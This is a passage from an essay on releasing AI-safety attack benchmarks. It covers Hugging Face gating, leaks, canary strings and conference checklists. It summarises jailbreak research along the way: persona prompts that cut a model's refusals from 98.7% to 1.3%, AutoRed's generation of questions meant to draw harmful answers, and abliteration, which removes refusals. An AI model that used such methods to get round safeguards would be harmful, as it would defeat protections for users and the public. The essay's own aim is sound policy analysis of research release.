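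An enclave protects the evaluator and the developer from each other, but it doesn't show the public that the prompts were well made or the judgements correct. Evaluators could make it more useful by publishing a hash of the prompts beforehand. The enclave would check that the prompts matched the hash before running them, and include this in its signed report. Outsiders would then know that the evaluator had used the file it committed to, which a hash alone can't prove. An auditor would still have to look at the prompts to assess their quality.

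The method could remove one of MLCommons's reasons for leaving closed commercial models out of version 1.0. But the evaluator would have to report any failures separately, because a developer that sees neither the prompts nor the responses can't tell from the test what to fix.

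## Whether access restrictions hold, and whom they exclude

Groups restrict access to attack material so that researchers can get it and attackers can't. Critics doubt that this does much more than make people fill in a form, and in some cases they are right. How well a restriction works depends on whether anyone checks the form, whether the same material is available elsewhere, and what recipients do with their copies.

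### How gating works on Hugging Face

Researchers often share datasets through Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. According to Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, the owner of a dataset can make people request access before they see the files. Approval is automatic by default, so anyone with an account who agrees to share their username and email address gets access immediately. Owners who want to review each request must switch to manual approval.

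The owner can add questions about an applicant's employer, country or purpose, and checkboxes for commitments such as not using the data commercially. The guide describes no step in which Hugging Face checks the answers. Unless the owner investigates, an applicant with a new email address can falsely claim to be a professor.

Owners can also block users in the European Union when a dataset's terms forbid distribution there. The site identifies a user's location by IP address, which people can disguise with widely available software, so the block stops honest researchers more reliably than attackers.

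Hugging Face grants access to individuals, so an approved researcher's colleagues have to apply separately. But if an organisation hosts the dataset, its own members don't have to apply unless the owner turns on an extra setting. A lab that hosts a dataset under an organisation account with many members could give them all access without noticing.

The owner can withdraw anyone's access without warning, which stops further downloads but does not remove existing copies. The owner can also download a list of everyone who applied, with email addresses and the dates of each request and decision. If approval is automatic, the gate provides little beyond this list, which may contain false names. If approval is manual, the owner also assesses each applicant, and the reliability of that assessment depends on how much effort the owner puts into it.

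### A gate around prompts that are already public

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) combines requests for harmful software from four public benchmarks into a bank of 1,554 prompts. Earlier benchmarks had often mixed requests to write a harmful program with requests to explain how one works, so a single refusal rate could not show which kind a model refused. Five language models sorted 3,133 candidate prompts into the two kinds by majority vote, and all five agreed on 69.3% of them.

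The bank was not yet open when the paper appeared in May 2026. Young and Moody planned to publish the labels and sorting code publicly and share the prompts on Hugging Face with "bona fide researchers" who ask. They would first give the maintainers of the four sources 14 days' notice. MLCommons gave AI developers the same period before publishing its results, but these maintainers have no model to repair, so the notice mainly lets them object.

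Two of the sources have no explicit licence, so their authors might object to the reuse of their prompts. Young and Moody include those prompts under their reading of fair use for research, and promise to remove a source's prompts within 30 days if its authors ask. The other two sources have the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the material.

| Source | Prompts in the bank | Licence | How to get them without applying |
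|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 473 | None stated | Download the source, since the bank includes every prompt |
| MalwareBench | 320 | None stated | Download the source's own filtered set |
| CySecBench | 632 | MIT | Pick them out of 12,662 prompts with the public labels |
| AdvBench | 129 | MIT | Pick them out of 520 prompts with the public labels |

Just over half of the bank, 793 prompts, therefore needs no sorting. Young and Moody point out that researchers can rebuild a companion set of 388 knowledge requests from AdvBench using the published labels. The same method should work for the rest of the bank.

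The gate adds little protection against misuse, because the bank consists mostly of plain requests. It doesn't prevent contamination either, because developers who collect training data from the web can pick up the originals. It does give Young and Moody a list of who has the prompts, so they could contact those people if a source's authors withdrew permission. Automatic approval would give them the same list without making researchers wait for a decision.

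The takedown promise is similarly limited. If both unlicensed sources withdrew, the bank would lose 51% of its prompts, but the originals and any downloaded copies would remain. Young and Moody would also keep the identifiers and labels so that others could still follow their results.

Restricting access makes more sense for attacks that nobody has published before. If access to FORTRESS had been restricted, for example, an attacker could not have downloaded its 500 expert-written prompts elsewhere.

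### What a signed agreement can enforce

If a recipient breaks a signed agreement, the owner can cut off their access, complain to their employer and, in principle, sue. These threats may deter a university researcher with a job and a reputation to lose, but they do little to deter someone who signed with a false name.

The owner also has to find out who broke the agreement. If 200 people hold identical copies, the owner cannot tell from a copy on a public forum who leaked it. The owner could give each recipient a slightly different version. Eight prompts with two equivalent wordings each allow 2^8 = 256 combinations, enough to tell 200 recipients apart. But a careful leaker could reword the prompts, and the owner would have to send each file separately instead of using one shared download.

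An agreement binds only the people who accept it. It does not bind someone who finds a leaked file on another website, just as a bounty NDA does not bind a second researcher who discovers the same jailbreak. Copyright might help the owner get the file removed, but only if the owner holds the rights to the prompts, and Young and Moody do not claim rights to theirs.

Conditions on use are also hard to enforce because a safety researcher and someone who wants an unrestricted model could truthfully describe the same experiment on the application form. Young and Moody permit research on "refusal directions", patterns inside a model linked to refusing a request, but forbid using the bank to get round the safety filters of deployed systems. One of their companion papers uses the bank to study abliteration, which removes a model's refusals by altering those patterns.

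### How restricted material escapes

The more people who are given restricted material, the more likely it is that one of them will leak it. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking it (a made-up figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200.

Prompts can leak without anyone intending harm. A researcher might upload them to a public code repository along with the scripts for an experiment, or print too many of them in an appendix. Someone else may then copy them to another page that has no access restrictions.

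Merging datasets can hide where prompts came from. JailbreakDB combines 48 sources, and other researchers may add it to a larger collection. If someone includes a gated dataset but drops its conditions, later users may never learn that the prompts were restricted. Young and Moody reduce this risk by recording the source of every prompt and keeping its original licence terms.

Testing can also leak prompts to the company that runs a commercial model, and perhaps to an intermediary service. Young and Moody labelled their candidate prompts by sending all of them through two such services to models from five developers. This did no harm because the prompts were public, but a group that labelled newly written attacks this way would share them with several companies before it had approved any request for access. Li, Suryanto and colleagues (2026) observe in *KaliBench* that some cybersecurity data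 is too sensitive to send to commercial models, which is one reason they focus on models that people can run themselves. Secure computation could avoid sharing the prompts, but few groups can use it yet.

People may be able to recreate a restricted dataset from its published method. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) had a language model write questions from the viewpoint of invented characters, and kept 7,162 that seemed likely to draw harmful answers. They plan to restrict access to the questions, but their appendix includes the instructions they gave the model.

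Those instructions also work with a small model that anyone can download. In a trial on 50,000 items, it produced 4,512 questions that the team's scoring program rated highly, compared with 1,944 from the much larger model the team had mainly used. The ratings are only predictions, and in a simpler test about a third of the questions the program classed as effective were not. To tell which questions work, someone without access to the dataset would have to build a similar program or try the questions on real models. A competent programmer could easily do either, but a beginner might not be able to.

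### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in every file. Model developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. Testers can also give a model the first part of the string and ask it to continue. If the last eight characters are random, each with 16 possible values, a model that has never seen them has about a one in four billion chance of guessing them all. A correct answer is strong evidence that the string was in the model's training data.

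If a model can reproduce a benchmark's canary string, the string was probably in its training data. This is weaker evidence that the prompts were there too, because the model may have learned the string from a web page that discusses it. Failure to reproduce the string proves even less, since models do not memorise everything they train on. Developers can also use the string to filter the benchmark out of training data, but this works only if they choose to search for it.

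Canary strings are also easily lost. Someone who copies the prompts into a spreadsheet, translates them or merges them with another collection may leave the string behind. Testers usually omit it when they send a prompt to a commercial model, because it could change the model's answer. The company's logs then contain the prompt without the string.

A canary string does not stop an attacker from using a prompt. Searching the web for the string can help the owner find carelessly posted copies, but anyone else who knows the string can do the same. For a fuller check, the owner could also search for distinctive sentences from the prompts, and ask a colleague to apply for access with a vague description to see whether the approver asks questions.

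### What conferences ask of authors

Conferences have some power over release because researchers want to publish there. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers that leave out its checklist. Authors state under item 11 whether they have described safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse". Reviewers take the answers into account, but "no" or "not applicable" is generally not a reason to reject a paper.

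Diao and colleagues answered "yes" for AutoRed, but described the release in three different ways:

- Under item 11, users must agree to a responsible-use policy.
- In the ethics statement, the team will carefully review each application.
- Under item 5, on open access, the team will release the full code and dataset on publication.

The first description would allow an automatic gate, the second requires manual approval, and the third could mean there is no gate. The team also writes under item 11 that it filtered out unsafe content, which is hard to reconcile with choosing questions because they can draw unsafe answers.

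Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, answered "not applicable", saying that their data came from existing public datasets and that they were not releasing a model. They openly released the code for their program, which repeatedly combines and alters descriptions of a character for a model to adopt and keeps those that lead to the fewest refusals.

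Item 11 gives them some support, since it mentions data and models but not code. But the guidelines define "not applicable" to mean that the paper poses no such risks, and the results suggest that it does. On GPT-4o-mini, the best description reduced refusals of 520 harmful requests from 98.7% to 1.3%. By itself, it raised harmful answers only from 4.8% to 5.0%, because the model mostly evaded the requests instead of refusing them. But combining it with an existing attack raised that attack's success rate from 48.1% to 68.1%.

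The descriptions are also new attack material, and Zhang and colleagues print some of them in an appendix. Anyone with the code can generate more, and the original search needed only four and a half hours on one graphics processor and paid access to the target model. The code is probably more reusable than AutoRed's fixed list of questions, yet it has fewer restrictions. NeurIPS could correct this by adding attack code and prompts to item 11.

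The checklist also encourages openness. Under item 5, NeurIPS will not reject a paper simply for withholding code, unless the code is central to the contribution, such as for a new open-source benchmark. A group that submits an attack benchmark may therefore face more pressure to publish its code than to restrict it.

Reviewers also cannot easily check a promised application process for access, because they usually finish their reviews before it opens. NeurIPS could require a working application page, with published criteria and a named approver, before it accepts the final version of a paper.

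### Whom gates exclude

Even a careful approver may turn away many more researchers than attackers. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a dataset and ten of them intend to misuse it. The approver rejects 80% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the honest ones. That stops eight attackers and excludes 99 researchers, about 12 for every attacker stopped. Two attackers still get the files, and either could publish them.

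These numbers are invented, and they leave out attackers who never apply because they don't want to give their names. Deterring those attackers may be the main benefit of a gate, particularly if they are beginners who could not recreate the material. But the example shows why a gate that catches most malicious applicants can still be unfair and let some of them through.

Access restrictions are most likely to exclude honest applicants whose credentials are hard to check. Zhu, Liu and Gu ask applicants for their affiliation and a data-handling plan. A strict approver could reject independent researchers such as Schwarz and Owiredu-Ashley because of the affiliation requirement, although both do this kind of work. Researchers in poorer countries may come from universities the approver doesn't know, or lack the secure storage that a good plan requires. They may also find it harder to pay for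 the computing needed to recreate a dataset, so restrictions that a well-funded attacker can get around may stop them completely.

A mistaken rejection can be permanent, because Hugging Face does not let rejected users apply again for the same dataset and leaves decisions entirely to the owner. Even approved researchers can be left without access. In *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, a forum user named Shao wrote that Meta had approved his request to use its models for academic research, but his Hugging Face account still had no access. Another user replied that approval by Meta and approval on Hugging Face were probably separate. This is one complaint about a model, so it is weak evidence of how often researchers have such problems with datasets.

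Access restrictions are a particular worry for a benchmark's critics, because its makers usually decide who may check it. A critic might want to examine the questions in AutoRed, for example. Diao and colleagues report that their most effective questions drew harmful answers from GPT-4o 81.83% of the time, but the examples they print include a question about security flaws in satellite communications, which GPT-4o answered with ordinary advice on encryption. DeepSeek's model flagged only 7.8% of the most effective questions as harmful. The team says this is because the questions hide their intent well, but many of them may be harmless.

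The team had three experts label 200 examples, and the automatic judge mostly agreed with them. That supports the reported success rates, but an outsider would need the questions and answers to find out how many of the "harmful" answers would actually help someone do harm. The team would decide whether to give the outsider access to this data, which could cast doubt on its own results.

### Making gates fairer

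Published criteria would help researchers without an institution if the criteria included other ways to qualify, such as previous publications, public code or a reference from an established researcher. The term "bona fide researcher" is too vague for applicants to know what evidence to send. Published criteria would also make it harder to reject a critic without a reason.

A response deadline, such as ten working days, would prevent owners from rejecting applicants by never replying. If the owner of dangerous material misses the deadline, the application should go to a second person rather than be approved automatically. Small teams may struggle to keep meeting deadlines years after a project ends, so they should name a successor or arrange for another organisation to take over.

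Benchmark owners can already allow appeals using Hugging Face's existing tools. A rejected user can't apply again, but the owner can change the rejection to an approval or return the request to the waiting list. The owner can also give a reason for the rejection in up to 200 characters. Someone who did not build the benchmark should decide the appeal, especially if the applicant has criticised the benchmark.

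Owners could also publish how many people they accept and how long decisions take, using the dates in Hugging Face's access records. If the form asks for country and affiliation, they could publish acceptance rates for each group without naming anyone. A low rate for independent researchers would give the owner a reason to review the rejections, though it would not prove bias, since their applications might be weaker.

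An independent gatekeeper could check a researcher once for several benchmarks. Hugging Face already lets paying organisations approve someone for a whole collection of datasets. Sharing a gatekeeper would save applicants time, and benchmark developers would no longer decide whether their own critics get access. But a mistake would apply to every benchmark in the collection, whether it shut out a legitimate researcher or admitted a malicious one. The gatekeeper should therefore hear appeals and require a separate application for the most dangerous material.

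For that material, a group could let researchers work on the group's computers and take away only their results. An outsider could relabel a sample of AutoRed's answers this way without keeping any prompts. The outsider should choose the sample at random, because AutoRed's team could otherwise select answers that support its results.
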